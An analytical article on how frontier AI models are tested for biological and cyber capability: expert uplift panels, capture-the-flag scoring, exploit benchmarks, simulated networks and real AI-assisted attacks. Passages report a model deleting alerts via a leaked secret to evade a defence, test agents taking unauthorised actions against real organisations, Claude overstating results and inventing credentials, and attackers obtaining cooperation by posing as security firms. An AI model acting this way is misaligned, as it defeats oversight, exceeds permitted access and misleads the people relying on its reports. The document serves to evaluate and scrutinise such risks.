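Anthropic addressed some of these problems in 2026. For Claude Mythos Preview, it had more than a dozen experts rate the model's uplift from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers insights few people in the world could provide. Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful sign of capability at the lower, novice-level threshold. For the higher threshold, it looked for a 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three. The median score was 2. Two biologists gave a 3, and nobody gave a 4.

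This is an improvement because readers can see what result would have counted. But the scale describes what an expert would find useful, so its link to novices is still weak.

The experts thought Mythos Preview helped most where the user knew least. One of them cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Anthropic reported that chemists testing Claude Mythos 5 two months later had nearly the opposite impression, that the model could do more when the user had more expertise. Both impressions could be right, since the model and the subject were different. But the caution about unseen errors is a good reason to discount the experts' impression of Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic also found that users of Claude Mythos 5.1 who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

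The ratings for Mythos 5.1 also show how far experts can disagree. Two of three chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it a 0, the score for a model no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search. If the first two ratings were 3s, the average would be 2, a score none of them gave. A summary in words could easily have hidden this disagreement. The biologists' median was again 2.

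Even with scales, the final decision requires judgment. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold, but that this was "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the later assessment, and recommended giving an outside assessor access to the unpublished data. Another LessWrong post, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, complained that tests for the higher threshold had drifted into "vibe checks" because models kept saturating the formal ones. That is too harsh on a structured panel with a published scale, but as written tests saturate, more of the decision does rest on the opinions of a few people.

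### The contrast with cyber

A cyber test usually ends in an outcome that a program can verify. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model either finds the hidden string or doesn't, so no expert has to judge how convincing its attempt looked. OpenAI could therefore run ChatGPT agent 16 times on each of more than 100 challenges. When it replaced its old challenges with a harder set, it ran two earlier models on the new set for a fair comparison. Repeating an expert exercise on old models would mean bringing back the same experts, and what they learned the first time could skew the comparison.

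Nobody can responsibly build a biological weapon to see whether a plan works. Researchers can instead test instructions on harmless organisms, as Active Site did, or ask experts to judge the plan on paper.

Automatic checking has limits in cyber as well. When models failed to complete an attack on a practice network, OpenAI tried to measure how far they had got, but it left out some necessary steps because they were hard to detect automatically, and it called the result only a rough measure of progress. A program can confirm that a model broke into a test machine, but a person has to judge whether that machine resembled a well-defended target.

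## Capture-the-flag challenges and exploit tasks

In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), a model attacks a vulnerable program or machine to find a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI's December warning about cyber capability cited one test result, a rise in its models' CTF score from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. But Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, found no improvement over GPT-5 when it tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its own challenges. Differences in how the two companies ran the model probably explain much of the disagreement.

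### What a CTF measures

In its capture-the-flag challenges, OpenAI gives the model a Linux computer with common security tools and lets it run commands. Some challenges require the model to attack a website. Others require it to work out what a program does without seeing the source code, take control of a running program, or break encryption that has been used incorrectly.

Each challenge tests a few technical skills under favourable conditions, with a deliberately planted flaw and nobody watching for intruders. OpenAI acknowledges that CTFs cover only "pre-scripted attack paths and isolated technical skills" and leave out much of a real operation, such as deceiving people or adapting to a defender's response. CTFs are therefore more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it. A model that can't exploit a planted flaw is unlikely to break into a well-defended company on its own,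 but one that can may still fail at the rest of a real attack.

#### One success in many attempts

OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports pass@12, the share of challenges that a model solves at least once in 12 attempts. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 11% of its attempts at each challenge would score about 75%, because its chance of failing 12 times in a row is 0.89^12, or about 25%.

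OpenAI adds that it records pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is one attempt. If that means picking the best 12 of the 16 attempts, the measure is really pass@16, and the same model would get credit about 85% of the time.

The more attempts testers allow, the less reliable a model has to be to get credit for a challenge. The table shows, for each number of attempts, the single-attempt success rate that gives a model a 50% chance of credit.

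| Tester | Attempts | Success rate needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 5 | 12.9% |
| OpenAI | 12 | 5.6% |
| Anthropic | 30 | 2.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10 to 200 | 6.7% to 0.3% |

Scores from different testers are therefore not comparable, even if their challenges are equally hard. But extra attempts make a failure more informative. A model that fails all of 30 independent attempts probably has a success rate below 10%, and one that fails all of 200 probably has a rate below 1.5%.

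### Claude Opus 4's results

Anthropic grouped its challenges by roughly how long a human expert would need to solve them. Easy challenges would take less than an hour and a half, medium ones up to four hours, and hard ones much longer. Claude Opus 4 had 30 attempts at each challenge.

| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 12 of 15 |
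| Cryptography | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 | 8 of 22 |
| Exploiting programs on a remote server | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 9 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 4 of 8 |
| Networks | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | – | 2 of 4 |
| All five | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 | 31 of 58 |

Opus 4 solved 23 of the 29 easy challenges but only 8 of the 29 harder ones, so its total for each category depends partly on how many of the challenges were easy. In web applications, 11 of the 15 were easy, compared with 7 of the 22 in cryptography. Opus 4 was probably better at web applications than at cryptography, since it also did better on the easy challenges there, but by less than the large gap in the totals suggests.

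Claude Sonnet 4, the smaller model, solved 25 of the 58. On Cybench, a public collection of 40 challenges from four competitions, both models solved 22 of the 39 that Anthropic ran. Anthropic included the Cybench results in its category totals, so they are not separate evidence.

Anthropic concluded that neither model had catastrophically dangerous cyber abilities. The results support this, because Opus 4 failed most of the medium and hard challenges even with 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic found no sign that refusals had lowered the scores. The evidence is thinner for some skills, such as difficult web attacks, because only four web challenges were above the easy level.

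### OpenAI's professional challenges

Until November, OpenAI reported CTF results at the high school, collegiate and professional levels. After that, it reported only the professional level. An in-house expert had assigned the levels by judging what skills each challenge required, and OpenAI gave no human scores for comparison. A score of 76% on professional challenges therefore doesn't show that the model was better than most professionals.

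OpenAI found that GPT-5, the starting point for its comparison, did worse on the professional challenges than the older o3. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, scored 50%, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max later scored 76%. OpenAI's set had just over 100 challenges in August across all three levels. Even if only 30 of them were professional, the rise of 49 percentage points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would mean about 15 more solved challenges, too many to attribute to chance.

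The success rate per attempt could still have risen by much less than 49 points. If all the challenges were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 2.6% of its attempts would score 27% on pass@12, and one that succeeded in about 11% would score 76%. Real challenges vary in difficulty, so the average gain per attempt was probably larger than in this example. But pass@12 can nearly triple while a model still fails most of its attempts.

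### CVE-Bench

OpenAI's results on CVE-Bench avoid this problem because the score is the success rate on a single attempt. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The benchmark has 40 tasks based on real flaws in free and open-source web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of them because it had trouble adapting the rest to its systems. The model receives a general description of its goal but not of the flaw, and it has no access to the source code, so it has to probe the application from outside.

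OpenAI calls this the "zero-day" configuration, a term that usually refers to flaws unknown to the software's makers. The flaws used here are already public, so a model may have read about them during training.

Scoring a single attempt shows whether a model finds these flaws consistently, which is more useful than knowing whether it can find them at all, because OpenAI's security experts consider them fairly straightforward. Consistency also matters because an attack on thousands of websites becomes more expensive and easier to detect if the model needs a dozen attempts at each one.

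GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80%, compared with 53% for an earlier OpenAI model. That is a gain of about nine tasks out of 34, so counting many attempts does not fully explain the improvement in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports scores of 87% and 90% for the next two Codex models. OpenAI averaged three attempts at each task for these scores, so they differ by about three successes in 102 attempts. OpenAI called the two models comparable but also read the difference as a sign of greater consistency, which three attempts per task are too few to support.

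OpenAI considers the benchmark a limited measure of overall risk because flaws in web applications matter less for serious operations than flaws in operating systems. But Anthropic calls web applications the largest target for cybercrime at scale. Both views can be right, because a model that is good at breaking into ordinary websites could cause a lot of crime without being able to cause a disaster.

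### Irregular's results and the dispute over elicitation

Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) also hides a flag in each of its challenges, which cover attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting flaws, and evading detection. In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones. GPT-5 had solved 17, 11 and 1. A gap of three challenges out of 41 is too small to show that the newer model was worse, but the result is very different from OpenAI's own.

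According to OpenAI, this is because Irregular did not make full use of "compaction". A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and security tools produce long logs that fill it quickly. Compaction lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Max condense the record of its work when the window is full and then continue. In its own tests, OpenAI let the model use up to ten context windows and attributed much of the improvement to this. Irregular had the necessary software but little time to experiment with it.

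Some evidence supports OpenAI's account. In December, OpenAI judged GPT-5.2 to be about as capable in cybersecurity as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max overall, but GPT-5.2 scored 11 points lower on CVE-Bench. OpenAI noted that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could use compaction to extend its work across several context windows. But the two models differed in their training, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of compaction. METR also tried compaction with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and, as OpenAI reported, did not find significantly better performance than with METR's usual set-up. However, METR was testing for other dangers, and its tasks may have filled the context window more slowly.

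Irregular's later results suggest that the limit on test length mattered too. In August, Irregular allowed GPT-5 only 50 turns, or rounds of interaction, per challenge. By December the limit was 1,000. The table gives the average success rates that OpenAI published for Irregular's tests.

| Model | Published | Turns allowed | Networks | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
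| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | – | 37% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 1,000 | 100% | 83% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (medium and hard challenges only) | December 2025 | 1,000 | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 1,000 | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 98% | 92% | 54% |

The network score rose from 37% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November to 100% for GPT-5.2 in December. If the two models were about equally capable, as OpenAI believed, most of that increase must have come from changes in the test, such as a higher turn limit or a different selection of challenges. Irregular's November result therefore probably understated what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do. OpenAI's internal safety advisers seem to have had a similar concern, since they recommended that the company keep making sure outside testers bring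 out its models' full ability.

Irregular's results still don't match OpenAI's ranking of its own models. OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its most capable cyber model so far, but when Irregular reran GPT-5.2 for comparison, GPT-5.2 scored 100%, 80% and 53%, at least as high as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category. The set-up may again be responsible, because GPT-5.2 ran in Irregular's own software and GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's, where it often gave up or asked for hints and Irregular had to restart it. GPT-5.2's evasion score also fell from 73% to 53% between the two rounds although the model was the same, so differences of 10 or 20 points between rows of the table may mean very little.

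OpenAI's starting point of 27% may also have been too low. XBOW (2025), a company that sells automated security testing, called OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5's offensive abilities conservative. XBOW has a commercial interest in showing what models can do, but other evidence supports this view. At two CTF competitions, corCTF and snakeCTF, GPT-5 outperformed about 90% of the human teams. Irregular found it capable of sophisticated attacks but unreliable, because it sometimes identified the right approach and then abandoned it for a simpler idea that didn't work. Better prompts and longer runs could greatly reduce such failures.

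Some of the rise from 27% to 76% therefore probably came from better elicitation rather than new skill. This hardly matters for judging present danger, because an attacker can also use compaction and run a model for a long time. It matters more for forecasting, because a company can switch from short runs to long ones only once. Projecting the whole rise forward would exaggerate how fast the models themselves were improving.

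### Public solutions and changing test sets

OpenAI takes its CTFs from public sources, and solvers often publish their solutions. A model might find one online or remember it from training. In July, OpenAI guarded against online lookup by focusing on results without web browsing, but this doesn't prevent a model from remembering solutions. A newer model may have seen more of them in training than an older one, so its score could rise without any gain in skill.

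Leaked solutions are probably not the main reason that scores rose in November on OpenAI's public challenges but not on Irregular's private ones. They would produce that pattern, but OpenAI's models also did much better on Irregular's challenges from December onwards. The age of a test can still matter a great deal. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the model OpenAI released in September 2026, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version covering June to August 2026. The newer version may be harder, but its material is also less likely to have been in the model's training data.

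Changes to the tests can mislead readers as well. In July 2025, OpenAI replaced its CTF set with a newer one and removed trivial challenges. Models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set, so comparing ChatGPT agent's results with those in earlier system cards would have shown a steep decline, and OpenAI warned against doing so. The rise from 27% to 76% isn't affected, because OpenAI tested both models after the change.

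Irregular's set changed too. In August it had 14 medium challenges, of which GPT-5 solved 8. By November it had 17, of which GPT-5 solved 11. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of the same 17, two fewer than GPT-5. Comparing that 9 with GPT-5's August total would wrongly suggest a small improvement.

### Saturation and harder tests

Google DeepMind's cyber skills benchmark was nearly saturated by November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, though with up to 200 attempts at each.

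By April 2026, OpenAI considered its professional CTFs saturated by GPT-5.5 and did not run them on the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, on 35 Cybench challenges, and it solved every one on all ten attempts. Eleven months earlier, Claude Opus 4 had solved 22 of 39 with 30 attempts at each.

The UK AI Security Institute had harder tasks left. It has a suite of 95 short cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, and GPT-5.5 scored 100% on the lower levels. On the expert level, the institute reported these results:

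| | At least one success in five attempts | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4% ± 19.8% | 52.4% ± 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.5% ± 12.9% | 66.7% ± 15.9% |

The scores for five attempts, and their margins of error, are consistent with a set of 21 expert tasks of which GPT-5.4 solved 15 and GPT-5.5 solved 19. A difference of four tasks is suggestive but not conclusive, and the institute described GPT-5.5's overall lead over other models as within the margin of error. It also found that scores kept improving as it let the models process more text, up to its limit of 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt, so a higher limit might have improved them further.

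GPT-5.5 also solved every one of Irregular's single-skill challenges at least once, including three that GPT-5.4 had failed. Irregular's second set, CyScenarioBench, requires the model to plan and carry out a multi-stage operation. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of its scenarios, although both had succeeded in most of their attempts at the network and exploitation challenges. This is good evidence that a model can have the separate skills an attack requires without being able to combine them. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of the 11 scenarios, but succeeded in only 26% of its attempts on average.

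Progress on evasion was much slower. GPT-5.5 scored 54% on Irregular's evasion challenges, up from GPT-5's 51% eight months earlier, while scores for networks and exploitation roughly doubled or more. This comparison is rough because Irregular changed its tests. But a CTF score that leaves out evasion will tend to overstate how well a model would do against an actively defended target.

In April, OpenAI also introduced VulnLMP, a test without planted flaws. A model searches widely used software, including web browsers, for unknown vulnerabilities, sometimes for several days. Nobody can have published the solutions, and the model is not guaranteed to find a way in. The results are hard to judge because making a program crash is much easier than taking control of it. OpenAI therefore treated crashes only as leads and required evidence that it could reproduce and check. GPT-5.5 found credible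 flaws but did not turn any of them into a complete working attack. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was in judging which leads deserved more effort.

By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without needing a human to direct every stage (*Safety overview*, 2026). Some exploit tests can still distinguish between models at this level. On ExploitGym, noze lists scores of 42.4% for Astra, 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 22.0% for Claude Opus 5. Astra's highest cyber scores come from a version without the public product's safeguards.

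## Simulated attacks on practice networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model attempts a whole operation instead of a single task. The testers set a goal, such as reaching a protected file, and the model has to explore the network, choose what to attack and use what it gains on one machine to reach the next. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the testers have already chosen the target, so the model has much less planning to do.

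A long operation is much harder to complete than any one of its steps. A model that completes each step 90% of the time, independently, would finish a 32-step operation in only about 3% of attempts. At 96% per step it would finish 27% of them, and at 98% it would finish 52%. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one, but this arithmetic shows how a model can do well on single tasks and still fail a range. Range results can also change suddenly, because a small gain in per-step reliability can take a model from almost always failing to regularly succeeding.

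Results from CAIBench, a collection of security tests, fit this pattern. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that models scored about 70% on its measures of knowledge but only 20–40% on multi-step tasks against an adversary. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) cites CAIBench as evidence that scores on isolated tasks do not reliably predict success in a whole operation.

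### OpenAI's range in 2025

In July, OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on two scenarios. The larger one imitated the network of a small online retailer, with four machines and a cloud store holding the data the model had to reach. The smaller one had two machines, and OpenAI considered it closer to a CTF than to a real network. In each scenario, OpenAI tested the models with no help, a rough plan, or partly written solution code. ChatGPT agent and two older models solved both scenarios with high accuracy when they had the code, but solved neither with the plan or without help.

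On the retailer's network, models without help found some of the machines but got little further. Given a plan that someone else had made, they made more progress but still fell well short of the goal. Poor planning and a lack of the technical skill to carry out a plan therefore both held the models back.

By August, OpenAI had five scenarios and ran 30 trials of each. GPT-5 solved none of them without hints. ChatGPT agent solved the two-machine scenario once in 30 trials, after failing all 16 in July. This doesn't show that the agent had improved, because a model that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average would fail 16 in a row more than half the time. The smaller GPT-5 mini solved the same scenario twice, and with hints it became the first model to solve the online retailer scenario. OpenAI thought GPT-5 did worse than GPT-5 mini because GPT-5 typically worked for a shorter time, so the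 August result probably understated what GPT-5 could do.

In November, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight scenarios that OpenAI scored, including the online retailer. It partly solved one and failed one. GPT-5 had failed all four scenarios OpenAI scored it on.

OpenAI had changed the test in the meantime. It added four scenarios, left one of the older five unscored, and began counting a scenario as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. The fairest comparison uses only the four scenarios scored in both versions of the test. GPT-5 passed none of these, GPT-5.1 passed one, GPT-5-Codex passed two and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. The new scoring can't explain that rise, because a model that failed all 30 trials in August would also have failed with only 16. The new scenarios make the improvement look smaller, since the partial result and the failure both came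 from them.

A pass is weak evidence of reliability, as with pass@12, because a model that succeeds in only 4% of its trials has about an even chance of passing. Some of the improvement probably also came from letting the model work for longer, as with the CTFs.

### A moving set of scenarios

OpenAI enlarged the range again in December and February. The table counts only passes without hints.

| Published | Model | Scenarios scored | Passed |
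|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 2 | 0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 5 | 0 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 8 | 6, plus 1 in part |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 11 | 9 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 | 8 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 15 | 9 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 15 | 12 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's pass rate fell from 82% in December to 60% in February because it failed all four of the newest scenarios. On the 15 scenarios used in February, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 80%, passing three more than the older model. Comparing that 80% with the older model's 82% from December would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's models had stopped improving.

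The December results show that a difference of one or two scenarios means little. OpenAI called GPT-5.2-Codex its most cyber-capable model so far, yet it passed fewer scenarios than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. If two models each had a 5% chance of succeeding in any one trial of a scenario, then about half the time one model would pass the scenario and the other would fail it.

OpenAI also seems to have scored GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex differently. In November, it gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only partial credit for one scenario because the model had used a misconfiguration the designers had not intended, and in December it recorded that result as a failure. It gave GPT-5.2-Codex a full pass on the same scenario, though that model had also solved it by an unintended route. Consistent scoring would have widened GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's lead from one scenario to two. In February, OpenAI patched an unintended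 flaw in the scenario, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed it.

GPT-5.3-Codex's other results are better evidence of progress. In one new scenario, it succeeded without the key technical details that earlier models had needed from OpenAI. In another, it found a recent flaw by probing the network, although OpenAI had expected models to read about the flaw on the web. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It still solved nothing in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, so its success on most of OpenAI's range did not carry over to operations designed outside OpenAI.

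### Anthropic's larger networks

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on three ranges it had built with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. Each had 25 to 50 machines, making it much larger than the online retailer's network. Anthropic called the ranges its most realistic assessment of the risk from autonomous cyber operations and treated such tests as key indicators of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 achieved "generally higher performance" than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three ranges. It gave no scores, number of attempts or pass mark, and it did not test Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 may have taken over entire networks or merely reached a few more machines than its predecessor. The result supports a claim that the models were improving but does not show how close they were to being dangerous.

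Opus 4 also worked through a harness called Incalmo, software that gives the model access to expert knowledge of such attacks. A harness can greatly affect the results. *Incalmo* (2025) describes tests of existing attack systems in ten simulated networks, with five trials in each, in which systems based on language models largely failed to attack multiple machines. Anthropic's result therefore measures the model and the harness together. This makes it relevant to one of the dangers Anthropic had in mind, a skilled group using its own software to run many attacks at once, but less relevant to a novice who has only the model.

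Without a harness, Opus 4 became the first Claude model to solve one of Anthropic's network challenges. These challenges were CTFs with a few connected machines, so they fall between a single task and a full cyber range.

### The missing defender

OpenAI published the shortcomings of its cyber range alongside the results. The simulated networks were not hardened, and they lacked the defences and monitoring that might get a model noticed and stopped. They also had less clutter than a network people have worked in for years, which made the best route to the goal easier to find.

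The lack of a defender probably matters most. A model on an undefended range can fail a dozen times without consequence before it finds an approach that works, but on a monitored network any of those attempts might alert the security team.

The effect of clutter is less clear. Old accounts and irrelevant files can slow a model down, but a network that has grown for years may also contain exploitable mistakes that no test designer would think to include.

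Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues measured the effect of a defender by running an AI attacker on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On networks of six and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag when they were undefended and none against the most effective defence. In a military intelligence scenario, it took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. The defender was less successful on a business network, where it slowed the attacker to a third of its undefended speed and reduced the number of machines taken over by 45%.

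Those figures can't be applied directly to an ordinary company. The defenders were AI agents, and in one setup a single agent had full control of every machine. They could repair weaknesses during the attack, which is especially effective on a practice network with few ways in. Sessions on the 6- and 30-machine networks lasted only an hour, so a defender could reduce the attacker's score to zero just by delaying it. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell security products or cyber ranges.

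A defender does not guarantee safety. When a smaller model defended the business network, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had. But it failed to replace the network's login credentials and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender. The study is good evidence that defence can turn an attacker's complete success into complete failure, so a score on an undefended practice network can't be converted into a success rate against a defended network.

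OpenAI added some simulated defences in February 2026. In one scenario, the network temporarily locked the model out if it set off too many alarms. GPT-5.3-Codex at first got around this by finding a secret that OpenAI's test software had exposed and using it to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model tried similar methods and failed. The first success is poor evidence about how the model would do against a properly configured monitoring system, because it relied on a mistake in the test software. OpenAI called the behaviour realistic, and a real intruder would also use any mistake available.

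#### Too high or too low

Other features of the ranges lead testers to underestimate models. A real attacker could give a model more time, better tools or advice from an expert. OpenAI saw ChatGPT agent's single success in August only because it ran more trials, and GPT-5 might have done better if it had worked for longer.

The results probably understate what the models of 2025 could do to a small, undefended network, and overstate how often those models would succeed against a well-defended one. OpenAI's threshold refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so the failures in July and August were fairly good evidence that models had not reached it. The passes in November were much weaker evidence that models were about to reach it. OpenAI took a similar view, calling strong results on its three cyber tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating.

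### The UK institute's ranges in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published more detailed results in 2026. Its range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. These averages are more useful than OpenAI's verdicts because they measure partial progress.

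Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, leaving the later steps untested.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview's gain on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly a fifth of the time. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence. As on AISI's shorter tasks,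 models kept making progress up to the token limit, here 100 million per attempt.

These networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. It faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. In July, AISI described its ranges as having the same gaps.

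More realistic tests can also be more dangerous. AISI had given models internet access because a human attacker would have it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 range runs that July took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In some runs, a badly written task had led the agent to conclude that there was no permitted solution. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had resumed most of its evaluations with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

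#### A hardened network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far and one of a series it built in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

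Antipov (2026) reported in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, a Russian-language news report, that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. This result suggests a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, far above the rate needed to pass OpenAI's range. At that price, an attacker could afford to try many networks. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

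Zero Energy addresses one of the main objections to earlier ranges, that a model only has to find an attack path someone left for it. It is also closer to the "reasonably hardened targets" in OpenAI's threshold than the ranges behind the 2025 claims were. But it is a single network, and a test against strong security controls doesn't show how a model would fare against a security team that notices an intruder and responds.

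## What has happened outside the tests

By the end of 2025, criminals and state-backed hackers had used an AI model in real attacks on dozens of organisations. No public record linked a model to a completed biological attack, either then or a year later. This difference is weaker evidence about the relative danger than it seems, because cyberattacks happen constantly and biological attacks are very rare.

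### Two campaigns in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and demand money for not publishing it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Besides giving advice, Claude worked inside the victims' networks, helped decide which data to take and drafted the demands. The criminal set the goal and supplied written instructions.

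Anthropic concluded that one person with a model could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. That is plausible, but a real crime has no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 17 victims the same person would have reached without Claude. Anthropic did not say how many victims paid. If each of the 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, far short of what OpenAI counts as severe harm.

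The second campaign was espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

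The 80–90% figure measures the amount of work, not its importance. Someone who spends ten minutes picking a target and approving an attack has done little of the work but made some of the most important decisions. The group had also built software that split the operation into small tasks and handed them to Claude. The campaign therefore doesn't show that a model could have run it alone.

Claude also made mistakes that would barely affect a capture-the-flag score. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as login details that did not work. A real network has no flag for a program to check, so the operators had to check Claude's results themselves, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

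A handful of successes in 30 is a low rate, but it may be enough for a spy. An attacker with an independent 10% chance of getting into each of 30 targets has about a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

In August 2025, GPT-5 failed every scenario on OpenAI's practice network when it had no hints. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September. The models came from different companies, but the larger difference is that OpenAI was testing a model on its own, while the spies could step in whenever theirs got stuck. GPT-5's failures therefore weren't evidence that a model would fail with this kind of human help.

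### What outside researchers questioned

Several security experts doubted that the espionage campaign had been as autonomous as Anthropic reported. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quoted one of them, Daniel Card, calling the announcement "a marketing stunt". Another, Kevin Beaumont, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that help other organisations check for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

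Anthropic's report partly answers Tentler. Claude cooperated because the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and each task looked harmless in isolation, but that does not explain how well it did the work. Beaumont's complaint is harder to dismiss because, without technical traces, outsiders could not check the number of intrusions or Claude's share of the work. They had to trust a company that was also promoting Claude for cyber defence.

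Anthropic's next account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), is easier to check. It covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes indicators of compromise for some operations. For one Russian espionage case, it also refers to a July Microsoft report on the same methods.

The report found that the approach seen in the November case had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. In most operations, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Criminals who broke into one software provider took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos.

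These cases make the disputed November account more believable, though most of the evidence still comes from the same company, Anthropic. They don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and can see only what people do with Claude. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines leaves no record with any AI company.

### Models under test that entered real systems

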